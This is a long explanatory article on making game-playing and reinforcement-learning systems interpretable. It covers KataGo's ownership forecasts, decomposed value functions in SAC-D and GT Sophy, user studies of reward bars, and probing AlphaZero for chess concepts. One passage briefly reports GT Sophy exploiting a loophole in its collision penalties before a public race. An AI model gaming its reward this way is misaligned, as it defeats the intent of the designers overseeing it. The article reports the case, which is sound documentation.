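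Later work qualified this result. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues trained ordinary networks on parity rules that depend on only a few of many inputs. The networks eventually learned the rules from the final answer, though training time still grew very quickly with the number of relevant inputs. Their error stayed almost flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, even though the parameters had been moving towards a solution all along. A developer who stops training while the error is flat may therefore wrongly conclude that the task needs to be divided.

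Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua showed in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that a task can also be divided within a single network, which learns to write out the intermediate answers one after another before it gives the final one. They proved that this makes some otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable, including parity, when training supplies correct answers to the intermediate steps.

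Go is much more forgiving than parity. A good value network helps even when the policy is poor, as DeepMind's ablations showed, so a program can get useful feedback on one part before the others work. In principle, the program doesn't need a separate policy. Jang points out that it could evaluate the position after every legal move, up to 361, and derive its move probabilities from those evaluations. He keeps a policy head partly to give the search an explicit policy to improve.

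*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) goes further with QZero, a program that learns Go using a single network of action values and no search during training. Merging policy and value doesn't always work, as Ota and colleagues' one-headed program failed badly. But QZero is strong evidence that Go can be learned without separating the two. A better argument for separating them in Go is that it speeds up learning and makes some faults easier to find.

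### Correcting one component at a time

DeepMind's ablations measured the effect of removing a part. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Besmira Nushi and colleagues instead tested the effect of improving one. They had people correct one component's output, then ran the rest of the system on it and measured whether the final result improved. A developer can use this method to estimate the benefit of a better component before spending months building it.

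The system wrote captions for photographs in three stages. A visual detector produced a list of words for things it recognised, with a confidence score for each. A language model used these words to write many possible sentences. A reranker then compared the sentences with the picture and chose one.

Workers recruited online corrected the output of each stage. They added objects and activities the detector had missed and removed ones it had wrongly identified. They removed the language model's ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences, and they picked the best caption from the reranker's leading candidates. Other people judged the final captions. With all the corrections in place, the number of satisfactory captions rose by about half.

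One of their examples shows why it is hard to say which component caused a mistake. The system described a picture of a teddy bear and a cake as "a blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed the bear with high confidence and a blender with lower confidence. The language model wrote the blender sentence but ranked it far below sensible ones, and the reranker then moved it to first place. Removing "blender" from the detector's list, deleting the absurd sentence, or choosing a better one at the end would each have prevented the caption, so the fact that one of these corrections works doesn't show that the other two components were sound.

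A correction can also fail to help. The detector may now list the right object, but the language model may not produce a good sentence about it, or the reranker may still rank another caption higher. Nushi and colleagues warn that correcting a component can even make the whole system worse. Later components may have been tuned to compensate for its usual errors, and the compensation causes new errors once the original ones are gone. AlphaGo had a milder version of this problem, since its search played worse with a stronger policy.

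Correcting components both separately and together can show how many errors come from their interaction. Suppose a captioning system produces 100 bad captions. Correcting the detector alone repairs 30, correcting the reranker alone repairs 20, and correcting both repairs 70. The separate corrections account for at most 50, so at least 20 captions need both. A team that improved only one component would not fix those 20, and it would be a mistake to blame them on either component alone.

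A developer can reasonably trace a fault to one part if correcting that part fixes the result and correcting the others does not. Jang's resignation problem would pass this test, because accurate late-game forecasts would correct the search's choice, while a better policy would only delay the mistake. AutoGo's trouble with living and dead groups might not pass, because the scoring rule is outside both heads and affects how each is trained.

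The test is harder to run on a Go program than on a captioning system, because people can correct a list of objects but can't easily tell whether a forecast of 70 percent should have been 55. A stronger program can sometimes make the corrections instead. Jang could put KataGo's forecasts into AutoGo's search, change nothing else, and see whether AutoGo still made a particular bad move. He would have to set KataGo to the rules people play by, or its forecasts could repeat the scoring fault he was trying to find.

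## KataGo and Gran Turismo: dividing the value estimate into named quantities

A win forecast is hard to check because it sums up the whole board in one number. A forecast about one corner, or about the likely margin of victory, is easier to check. KataGo, the program that AutoGo trained against, makes forecasts like these alongside its estimate of who will win. Researchers working on video games and simulated robots have gone further by building the value estimate itself out of named parts.

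### Who will own each point

KataGo is the work of David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a design much like AlphaGo Zero's, except that the value head has three main outputs:

- the probability that the player to move will win;
- a number between −1 and +1 for each point on the board, which estimates who will own that point when the game ends;
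- a probability for every possible final score difference.

Wu added the second and third because a win or loss gives the network only one result to learn from per game. But that result follows from the final score, and the score follows from who owns each point. A finished game on the full board shows the owner of each of the 361 points as well as the winner. A resigned game lacks this ownership information, but KataGo plays its training games to the end. This also avoids the shortage of late positions that Jang warned about.

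During training, the software adds an ownership error to the usual errors for policy and result:

ownership error = −(1.5 / b²) · Σ o · log ô

Here b is the width of the board, and the sum covers every point and both players. For each player, o is 1 if that player ended up with the point and 0 if not, and ô is the probability the network gave to that player ending up with it. The score has two error terms. The first rewards the network for putting probability on the exact score, but it penalises a guess two points off as much as one sixty points off. The second penalises the more distant guess more.

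Suppose Black loses because a group occupying 20 points in a corner dies. The network had given Black a 90 percent chance of keeping each of those points, and had given the correct owner a 95 percent chance on each of the other 341. The 20 points make up less than 6 percent of the board but nearly three quarters of the ownership error, so training mostly corrects the network's judgement of that corner. If the network learned only from the result, it would need many games to work out which part of the board it had misjudged.

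Wu suggests a general rule from this. If a target is a sum or a logical combination of smaller events, or correlates strongly with them, training a network to predict those events will probably help. The experiment in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues supplied the direction of each line fits this rule.

To measure the benefit, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one feature at a time. The last column shows how much more computation each version needed than the full program to reach the same strength.

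| Feature removed | Elo | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | – |
| Ownership and score predictions | 1,139 | 1.65 times |
| Layers that pool information from the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 times |
| Varying the length of the search between moves | 1,242 | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 times |
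| Forced exploration, with corrected policy targets | 1,276 | 1.25 times |

Removing the ownership and score predictions weakened the program most. A gap of 190 points means the full program would win about three quarters of its games against the version without them. The benefit lasted to the end of these runs, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals. Wu warns that the factors are approximate and would probably differ in a full-length run. The experiment removed both kinds of prediction together, so it can't show which mattered more.

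This result is in tension with Sutton's advice against building in human knowledge, because ownership is highly specific to Go. But Wu supplied the definition of the score, which is part of the rules, and left the network to learn how to recognise territory and predict the score. The benefit also seems to depend on how a program is trained, since Jang found some of KataGo's extra targets unnecessary once a program had strong opponents to learn from.

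### Reading an ownership map

Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, shared coloured maps of the network's ownership forecasts for common corner positions. In the maps, a black stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges, had a much weaker hold on its corner than one on the 3-4 or 3-3 point.

They also showed patches of likely white ownership next to a black stone, where White had not yet played. lightvector explained that the network predicted White would approach there later and keep the stone. This pleased Uberdude, the amateur 4-dan who had discussed game 4 of the Lee Sedol match. Traditional influence maps spread a stone's influence outward by a fixed formula and cannot show where the opponent is likely to invade.

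Another player asked why White seemed more likely to end up with the 3-3 point than with the 2-2 point, which is deeper in the corner. The answer was that a white stone that invades at 3-3 usually survives, but Black sometimes still gets the 2-2 point behind it. The map therefore shows how KataGo expects the game to end, not what each side controls now. If the network's preferred openings change, the map may change too.

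Someone else asked whether adding up the map would give the score. lightvector replied that it would give an estimate, but perhaps a poor one, because small errors could accumulate. If every point on a full board were wrong by 0.02 in the same direction, the total would be wrong by about 7 points, roughly the value of komi. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel and leave an error of about 0.4 points. Training on individual points does little to prevent errors in the same direction, so KataGo needs a separate score output.

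Nor does the expected score determine who will win. Consider three positions in which Black's average lead is 2.5 points:

- Every point is settled. Black is certain to win by 2.5.
- One fight will decide 30 points, all of which go to the same player. Black has an even chance of winning by 32.5 or losing by 27.5.
- Thirty separate points are each undecided, with an even chance of going either way. Black wins about 71 percent of the time.

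The map can distinguish the first position from the second and third, because it would show 30 points near zero in both of the latter. But it would look the same for those two, since it forecasts each point separately and doesn't show which points will change hands together. The score output can tell them apart, because its distribution would have two distant peaks in the second position and one central peak in the third.

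A player who uses KataGo for analysis can see its expected score and ownership map while it searches. These would have been useful for diagnosing AlphaGo's delusions about which groups were alive. An ownership map would show the misjudged group in the wrong colour, whereas a wrong win probability doesn't show where the error is. However, the map can repeat the network's mistake, and KataGo also badly misjudges some unusual positions.

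KataGo's network calculates the map and the win forecast separately from the same earlier layers, so the map isn't the reason for the forecast. In principle the two could be inconsistent, as the outputs of a policy head and a value head can be. The search doesn't use the map to choose moves either.

It does use the score. Unlike AlphaGo's search, KataGo's maximises the sum of a winning term, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a smaller score term:

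score term = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

In this formula x is the final score difference, x₀ is the difference the network expects at the start of the search, and c was 0.4 for most of the main run. On a full board, finishing 10 points above the expected score adds 0.12, as much as a rise of 6 percentage points in the chance of winning. The next 10 points add only 0.08. Wu included this term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games. The term also lets someone trying to explain one of KataGo's moves ask whether the program chose it for safety or for points.

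### Splitting a driver's reward

In many other tasks, a program collects rewards throughout, and designers often build the reward from several parts. Sony AI, a research company within Sony, developed Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) to race in the driving game Gran Turismo. AIwire (2022) reports that the program received a reward for progress around the track and penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* explains that designers could not easily write down the right braking points and driving lines, so they specified basic objectives and let the program learn how to balance them.

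That balance caused trouble in races against people. A week before GT Sophy's first public event, a test race showed that the agent had found a loophole in the penalties. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, the team responded with separate penalties, which the software added together, for any collision, for hitting a car from behind and, on one track, for unsporting collisions. GT Sophy is now a permanent feature of the game, as Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) notes.

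GT Sophy's value function estimates the total future reward for each possible action. If GT Sophy brakes unexpectedly, that total can't show whether it was avoiding a wall or another car. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that keeps the parts of that total separate. The researchers also work at Sony AI, and six of the seven had worked on GT Sophy, but they tested the method on simpler simulations, not on Gran Turismo.

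Their method applies when the reward is a weighted sum of components, R = Σ wᵢRᵢ. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the program can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. (In AlphaGo's search, Q meant an average of evaluations.) Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the action value splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

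Each Qᵢ is the expected future total of one component, such as collision penalties. This equation is exact for the true values, so the division loses nothing in principle. MacGlashan and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic, or SAC, a common method of training an actor and a critic. The new version, SAC-D, gives the critic one output per component and trains it as follows:

1. The program takes action a in state s, reaches a new state s′, and receives a separate reward rᵢ for each component.
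2. The policy picks a next action, a′.
3. For each component, the software computes a target, yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.
4. It adjusts the critic to bring each Qᵢ(s, a) closer to its target.
5. It adjusts the policy to raise the weighted total of all the Qᵢ. SAC also rewards some randomness in the policy, and SAC-D treats this reward as one more component.

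In step 3, every component has to use the same next action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues tested an earlier method that instead trains each component as if the program would go on to do whatever is best for that component alone. In a small grid world, a program trained this way stood directly below a treasure worth 15 and kept walking into a wall instead of taking it.

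The component estimates explain this behaviour. Taking the treasure ends the game, so its total is 15. After a step into the wall, the treasure component still predicts about 15, based on the program taking the treasure next. The gold component predicts, say, another 9, based on the program going for some gold bars instead. The total of 24 looks better, but the program can't take the treasure and go for gold on the same step. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that a simple version of their own method, which uses the same next action for all components, converges to the correct value for each one.

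Dividing the critic also made learning harder at first. MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC-D with ordinary SAC on eight simulated control tasks, and a straightforward version of SAC-D did significantly worse. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. One problem was that the straightforward version did this separately for each component. Suppose one critic predicts +10 for progress and −4 for collisions, and the other predicts +8 and −1. Their totals are 6 and 7. Taking the lower number for each component gives 8 − 4 = 4, which is lower than either total. The improved version of SAC-D takes all its components from the critic with the lower total, which here is 6.

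Improving one component's forecast can also make another's worse, since all of them share a network. On a task called Ant, SAC-D did worse than every other method until the team added a known technique that favours the component making the least progress. With both changes, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall, though its results varied more. It did much better on a difficult walking task, but MacGlashan and colleagues make no strong claim about when to expect such gains.

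### Two actions with nearly the same total

In slides for their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues imagine asking a program why it chose one action over another. The only answer available is that it valued the first at about 243.7 and the second at about 239.3. Suppose these are the values for a racing car that has caught up with a rival at a corner. It can brake and follow, or try to pass on the inside. With all weights equal to 1, the components might look like this:

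| Component | Follow | Pass | Follow minus pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 246.0 | 262.0 | −16.0 |
| Leaving the track | −0.8 | −6.2 | +5.4 |
| Hitting a wall | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Collisions | −1.0 | −15.0 | +14.0 |
| Total | 243.7 | 239.3 | +4.4 |

The totals for passing and following differ by less than 2 percent, but the components show that the two plans are very different. Passing is much faster but much more likely to end in a collision. Following has the higher total only because the penalties for passing slightly outweigh the progress lost by following.

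Juozapaitis and colleagues also shorten such explanations by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Following scores 16.0 lower on progress. Fewer collisions add back 14.0, which isn't enough, but the lower risk of leaving the track brings the total gain to 19.4. The short explanation, which can leave out the wall, is that the car follows to avoid collisions and stay on the track, despite losing progress.

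A designer could also recalculate the values with different weights. If collisions counted for half as much, following would be worth 244.2 and passing 246.8, so the car would try to pass. But MacGlashan and colleagues warn that this predicts only the immediate change. Each forecast is for a car that keeps driving as it does now. After retraining with the lower penalty, the car might drive much more aggressively everywhere, and all the forecasts would change.

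### Influence, and the faults it exposed

In the example, progress is by far the largest number in both columns, but a large number need not affect the decision. If every action earned the same progress, that component would have no effect on which one the program chose. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's *influence*, which is roughly how much the program's choice would shift without it. For continuous actions such as steering, they compute

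influence of component i = λ · ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, ∇ₐ gives the direction and steepness of the change in value when the action changes slightly, and λ is a step size. Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, this measures how steeply wᵢQᵢ changes around the chosen action. Suppose turning the wheel one degree further inward raises the progress forecast by 0.5, lowers the collision forecast by 3, and leaves the other forecasts unchanged. The collision component then has 3/3.5, or 86 percent, of the influence, even if the progress forecast is 246 and the collision forecast is −1.

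Because influence depends on small changes, it can miss a component that matters only in the choice between two very different actions, such as following and passing. It is better suited to showing which components are guiding the program's actions from moment to moment. In one test, a simulated walking robot responded mostly to its reward for moving forward, but the penalty for falling became the main influence when the robot was about to step into a pit.

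MacGlashan and colleagues used the components to find several faults. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a program lands a spacecraft, the forecasts for most components matched the rewards the program later received. But the forecast for a successful landing stayed flat after touchdown, when it should have changed as the reward approached. The simulator waited many steps before giving the landing reward, and the program's inputs stayed constant during the wait, so the program could not predict when the reward would come. Adding an input for the time since the spacecraft stopped moving made the forecasts much more accurate.

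The same simulation penalizes crashing, so the crash forecast should never be positive. But after the program learned to land, the forecast kept drifting above zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found a more extreme case with the older method, which predicted large positive values for penalties. They traced it to the software that adjusts the parameters, which can produce small positive errors early in training. Each forecast helps set the targets for later ones, so the errors grew. A total value would hide this kind of mistake, because totals can reasonably be positive or negative. When MacGlashan and colleagues forced the crash forecast to stay below zero, it became easier to interpret, but the program didn't land any better.

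On the difficult walking task, some robots learned to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it learns to avoid falling before it learns that walking earns reward. The team started with the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and gradually raised it, and the robots then made faster progress early on.

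These are good examples of faults that a designer could see in the components but not in the total. They are weaker evidence of better performance, because SAC-D eventually learned both tasks well without the repairs. MacGlashan and colleagues chose familiar tasks for demonstration, and argue that the savings would matter more on new problems where each failed attempt uses a lot of resources.

Both groups also noticed that programs playing Lunar Lander responded mainly to *shaping rewards*, which designers add only to guide learning, such as a reward for staying upright. The program Juozapaitis and colleagues studied landed safely, but near the landing pad, where they expected avoiding a crash to matter most, the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad decided its actions.

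### What people learn from reward bars

Researchers who design these systems know what each component means. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether reward decomposition also helps people without AI training. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI.

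The participants watched a program play a simple strategy game they had not seen before. Its tank sat in the middle of four quadrants and had to attack something in one of them. The program earned points for attacking enemies and lost points when it or its allies were harmed. It had learned six types of reward, each with a separate small network, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

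Each participant watched 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted what the tank would attack and explained why. They then saw the program's choice, along with one of four kinds of explanation:

- none;
- *reward bars*, which showed the predicted future score of each type for each action;
- *saliency maps*, which highlighted the objects that most affected those predictions;
- both the bars and the maps.

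At the end, everyone described how the program made its decisions. Researchers scored the descriptions by whether they included four basic ideas, for example that the program tried to maximise its score.

People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw none (p = 0.005), but people who saw only one kind did not. When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

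The bars also helped some people find a fault. The program predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. During training, it had sometimes made random attacks, some of them on allies, and it had learned to predict more of these. The random attacks stopped after training, but the predictions didn't change. Only eight participants noticed this excessive caution, and all eight had seen the bars.

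The predictions were much less encouraging, and no group got better over time. Participants predicted each decision before seeing any explanation of it, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier decisions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. One person with no explanation correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while someone with both tried to weigh several factors and got it wrong.

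Reward bars did seem to help people predict how the program would treat enemy tanks, which it ignored unless there was no other enemy. This surprised most people, who expected it to protect a friendly city from a tank. At the three decisions involving tanks, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. None of the six reward types refers to tanks, so people could have noticed from the bars that the program had little to gain from attacking one. At another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the program attended to its own health. The bars showed the gains and losses the program predicted, but not which parts of the game led to those predictions.

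*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer report on the same experiment, also covers how demanding people found the task. People who saw reward bars found it significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps. Those who saw both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The report recommends letting people ask for an explanation when they need one.

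The game was simple and the participants were mostly students, so these results may not apply to more complex programs or to experts. The results do show that describing a program and predicting what it will do are different skills. This matters for Filan's challenge, which made prediction one of its tests.

Later work has found clearer benefits on a narrower task. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that reward decomposition helped people judge which rewards a program gave more weight to, both in a driving simulation and in Pacman. Adding selected clips of the program's behaviour didn't improve their judgements further overall, though the clips seemed to help in the driving simulation when the program weighted the rewards nearly equally. This is a fairly easy test for reward decomposition, because the bars nearly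 show the answer.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that several projects combine reward decomposition with other explanations. For example, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) also shows what would have happened if the program had acted differently. This could make a bar for collisions more concrete, because people would also see the collision the program was trying to avoid.

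### Quantities nobody named

These explanations depend on someone choosing useful parts. GT Sophy's designers added a separate penalty for hitting a car from behind only after they saw a need for it. If a single penalty covers both careless and deliberate collisions, a decomposed value will show that the program predicts collisions but not which kind. A program may also seek a reward in a way its designers never imagined, and the decomposed value will show only the name they gave that reward, not how the program is seeking it.

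In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri (2025) divides forecasts by time instead. For each action, the method predicts what will happen at each of the next several steps. It could distinguish a collision predicted at the next corner from one predicted a lap later, which a single collision forecast would merge. But someone still has to choose which outcomes to predict.

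Reward decomposition also needs a reward that is the sum of separate parts. A Go program trained only to win gets a single reward at the end of the game, which is not a sum of smaller rewards. KataGo could use ownership because the rules connect it to the result, but its 361 ownership forecasts don't add up to a probability of winning, as the three positions with the same expected lead show. Chess has no equivalent count of squares, because its result depends on checkmate.

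Even when the parts add up exactly, a network still computes each one, so the reasons behind each number can remain unclear. In the racing example, an engineer could learn that the car held back because the network predicted −15 for collisions, but not why the prediction was −15 rather than −5. Anderson and colleagues' saliency maps go a little further by showing which objects affect a forecast, though not how the network combines them. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that these forecasts are the program's beliefs and may be wrong.

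A network can also represent a useful quantity that it was not trained to predict. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the developer of a smaller Go network describes internal activity that a Go player would easily recognise as territory or predicted ownership. That network was trained only on the next moves of human players, never on the result or score of a game.

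## AlphaZero: human concepts inside a chess network

The small Go network learned by imitating human moves, so it could have picked up an idea such as territory from the players. AlphaZero, which has a merged two-headed network like AlphaGo Zero's, is a harder test because it learned chess entirely by self-play. If its internal activity resembles human chess knowledge, it didn't get that knowledge from human games.

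In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such resemblances. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and one, Vladimir Kramnik, was world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. In the abstract of the 2021 preprint, they wrote that if strong networks represent nothing that people would recognise, people will have trouble understanding even a faithful explanation of the networks' decisions.

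Chess suits this kind of search because programmers have already turned many of its ideas into code. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, scores positions much as Deep Blue did, by adding up scores for *material* (which pieces each side has), *mobility* (how freely they can move), king safety and other factors. McGrath and colleagues used these scores as definitions of concepts and wrote code for another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

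### How a probe works

A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a chosen concept from a network's internal activity. To build one for mobility, the researchers did the following:

1. They computed Stockfish's mobility score, c, for 100,000 positions from human games.
2. They ran each position through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity, z, at one layer. This is 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all.
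3. They found the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average of (w · z + b − c)² plus a penalty, λ‖w‖₁.
4. They tested the probe on 30,000 new positions.

The penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a few of the 16,384 numbers. AlphaZero's parameters stay fixed. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts its total into a probability.

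For numerical concepts, a probe's score is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. If mobility scores have a standard deviation of 50 and the probe's typical error is 20, r² is 1 − 20²/50², or 0.84. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero and 90 percent accuracy scores 0.8.

The probe has to be simple because the board already determines every concept on the list. A powerful probe could work out from the raw position whether White can capture the queen, so its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. A weighted sum of the raw inputs can't easily do this, because the answer depends on the combination of an attacker on one square, the queen on another, and nothing in the way. If a weighted sum of layer 8's activations gives the right answer, the earlier layers have probably computed that combination.

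The study used three controls. Probes on the raw input showed how well a weighted sum could predict concepts without the network. Probes on an untrained network with random parameters showed how much of the accuracy came merely from expanding a position into thousands of numbers. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere, so the method wasn't finding patterns in noise.

### What the probes could read

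McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many stages of training. They plotted the probes' scores to show when and where in the network each concept became readable.

For many concepts, the probes' scores stayed low at every layer until about step 32,000 of a million training steps. After that point in training, scores rose quickly across the first layers and levelled off, usually by the tenth of 20. The probes could predict many concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. They predicted Stockfish's total score for a position best at layer 10.

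One exception was whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. This became easier to read all the way through the network, which suggests that later layers still work out the consequences of possible moves.

Other concepts became harder to read. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read in the later layers. *Imbalance*, Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, was readable in early layers but not in the last layer the two heads share.

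A low score means that no sparse weighted sum of the network's activity matches Stockfish's formula for a threat. AlphaZero may still have a notion of a threat, since a stronger player may count different things as threats.

The probe's largest errors on the total score support this. In 12 of the most extreme cases, the probe scored White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and each time White could recapture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish extends its search during an exchange, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little.

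If so, what a value function needs to contain depends on the search that uses it. Someone who studied only the value function or only the search could mistake this difference for a disagreement about chess.

### Rebuilding the value from familiar concepts

The probes show which concepts a person can read from the network. McGrath and colleagues also asked how these concepts relate to its judgement of who is winning. They tried to reproduce the value head's forecast, v, using only a short list of concepts, c:

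v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

The tanh function maps any total to a number between −1 and +1, as the value head does. Suppose an extra pawn adds 0.2 to the total and an extra queen adds 1.8. A one-pawn lead then gives a forecast of 0.20, and a one-queen lead gives 0.95.

They first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights, averaged over three training runs, had settled close to the values that chess books give, such as about five pawns for a rook.

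They then used six of Stockfish's broader scores, rescaled to make the weights comparable. Material and space were the first to have detectable weight, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights grew substantially only from about 32,000, when the probes also began to predict them well. Imbalance briefly had a tiny weight, which then fell back to about zero.

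Kramnik's reading of AlphaZero's games gives partly independent support for the order the weights suggest, with material first and king safety later. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions from different stages of training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which he thought had only a crude grasp of material. The version from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 by 79 wins to one, with 20 draws, and he thought the main difference was a better understanding of king safety.

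The formula is only an approximation, and the main article gives its weights but not how much of the value they account for. Some of the remainder could come from familiar concepts missing from the list, and some from interactions between concepts, so it doesn't have to consist of ideas that people lack.

Suppose an exposed king lowers the correct forecast by 0.6 when the queens are on the board and has no effect once they are gone. If half the positions are of each kind, a formula that always subtracts the same amount for an exposed king has an average error of at least 0.3. Any chess player understands both "exposed king" and "queens on the board", but describing this judgement in human terms also requires knowing how the concepts modify each other, which a list of weights doesn't show.

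Even a perfect match would not prove that AlphaZero reaches its judgements by adding up the same considerations as humans. Extra material helps to win games, so any accurate forecast will tend to favour the side with an extra queen, however a network computes it. The weights are good evidence that AlphaZero's judgements broadly agree with human ones, but much weaker evidence that it reaches them in the same way.

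### Looking without a list

Because a probe can find only the concepts someone thought to look for, McGrath and colleagues also used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which doesn't need a list of concepts. It approximates a layer's activity as a sum of recurring patterns, called factors, each present in some amount in each position. The amounts can't be negative, so one factor can't cancel another, and the factors often resemble separate parts.

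People could recognise a meaning in several of AlphaZero's factors, but not in most of those from the later layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded from this, and from the levelling off around layer 10, that their concepts mainly describe the earlier layers. The layers closest to the policy and value heads are therefore the least understood.

Some of what remains may have no deeper reason behind it, as Donald Hobson suggested in the discussion of Filan's challenge. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, in which many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two runs gave the knight move priors of 93 and 89 percent. The other two gave it 6 and 8 percent and strongly favoured the pawn move. An explanation of why one network favours the knight move might have to refer to accidents of its training, because neither move is clearly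 better.

### Finding concepts that people lack

If part of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to people, probes for familiar concepts will miss it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge and teach it to grandmasters. Five of the six researchers had worked on the earlier study. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

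They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can use to solve a task, and represent it as a direction in the network's activity. To find candidates, they compare plans that AlphaZero's search preferred with plans it rejected:

1. AlphaZero searches from a position. The researchers record its preferred line of play and a clearly worse one.
2. They run the network on the positions in both lines and record its activity at each step t, as zₜ⁺ for the better line and zₜ⁻ for the worse.
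3. They look for the vector v with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, that satisfies v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the better line's activity minus the worse line's was (1, −3, 0) at the first step and (2, 1, −1) at the second. The vector (1, 0, 0) works, because the first number is higher in the better line both times. The vector (0, 1, 0) fails at the first step. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so a working version has to require some minimum gap.)

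The researchers reverse the inequality to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also compare the preferred line with worse lines that branch off a few moves later, so fewer vectors fit by chance.

To check the method, Schut and colleagues tested it on concepts people had already labelled. At the last shared layer, the condition held on new examples 99 percent of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92 percent for strategic themes and 76 percent for Stockfish's concepts. A random direction would satisfy the condition about 50 percent of the time.

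To find new concepts, the researchers started with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself. They kept 3,974 positions in which the final network chose a different move from an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower. AlphaZero probably learned whatever explains these new choices late in training, when it was already very strong.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

This produced many vectors, some of which fitted only a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it distinguished AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the positions to match the final version's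 policy, then tested it on the rest.

Training on any positions from a stronger player might help a student, so the researchers trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The student trained on positions that illustrated the concept improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of these positions, it played positions of that kind as well as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

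The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, then counted the independent directions in each set. At the last shared layer, the human games had 7,857 and AlphaZero's had 8,269, about 5 percent more. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human ones, no matter how many directions they used.

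The second filter removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first. If the process had started with 1,000 concepts, about 24 would have passed the first filter and 17 or 18 would have passed both.

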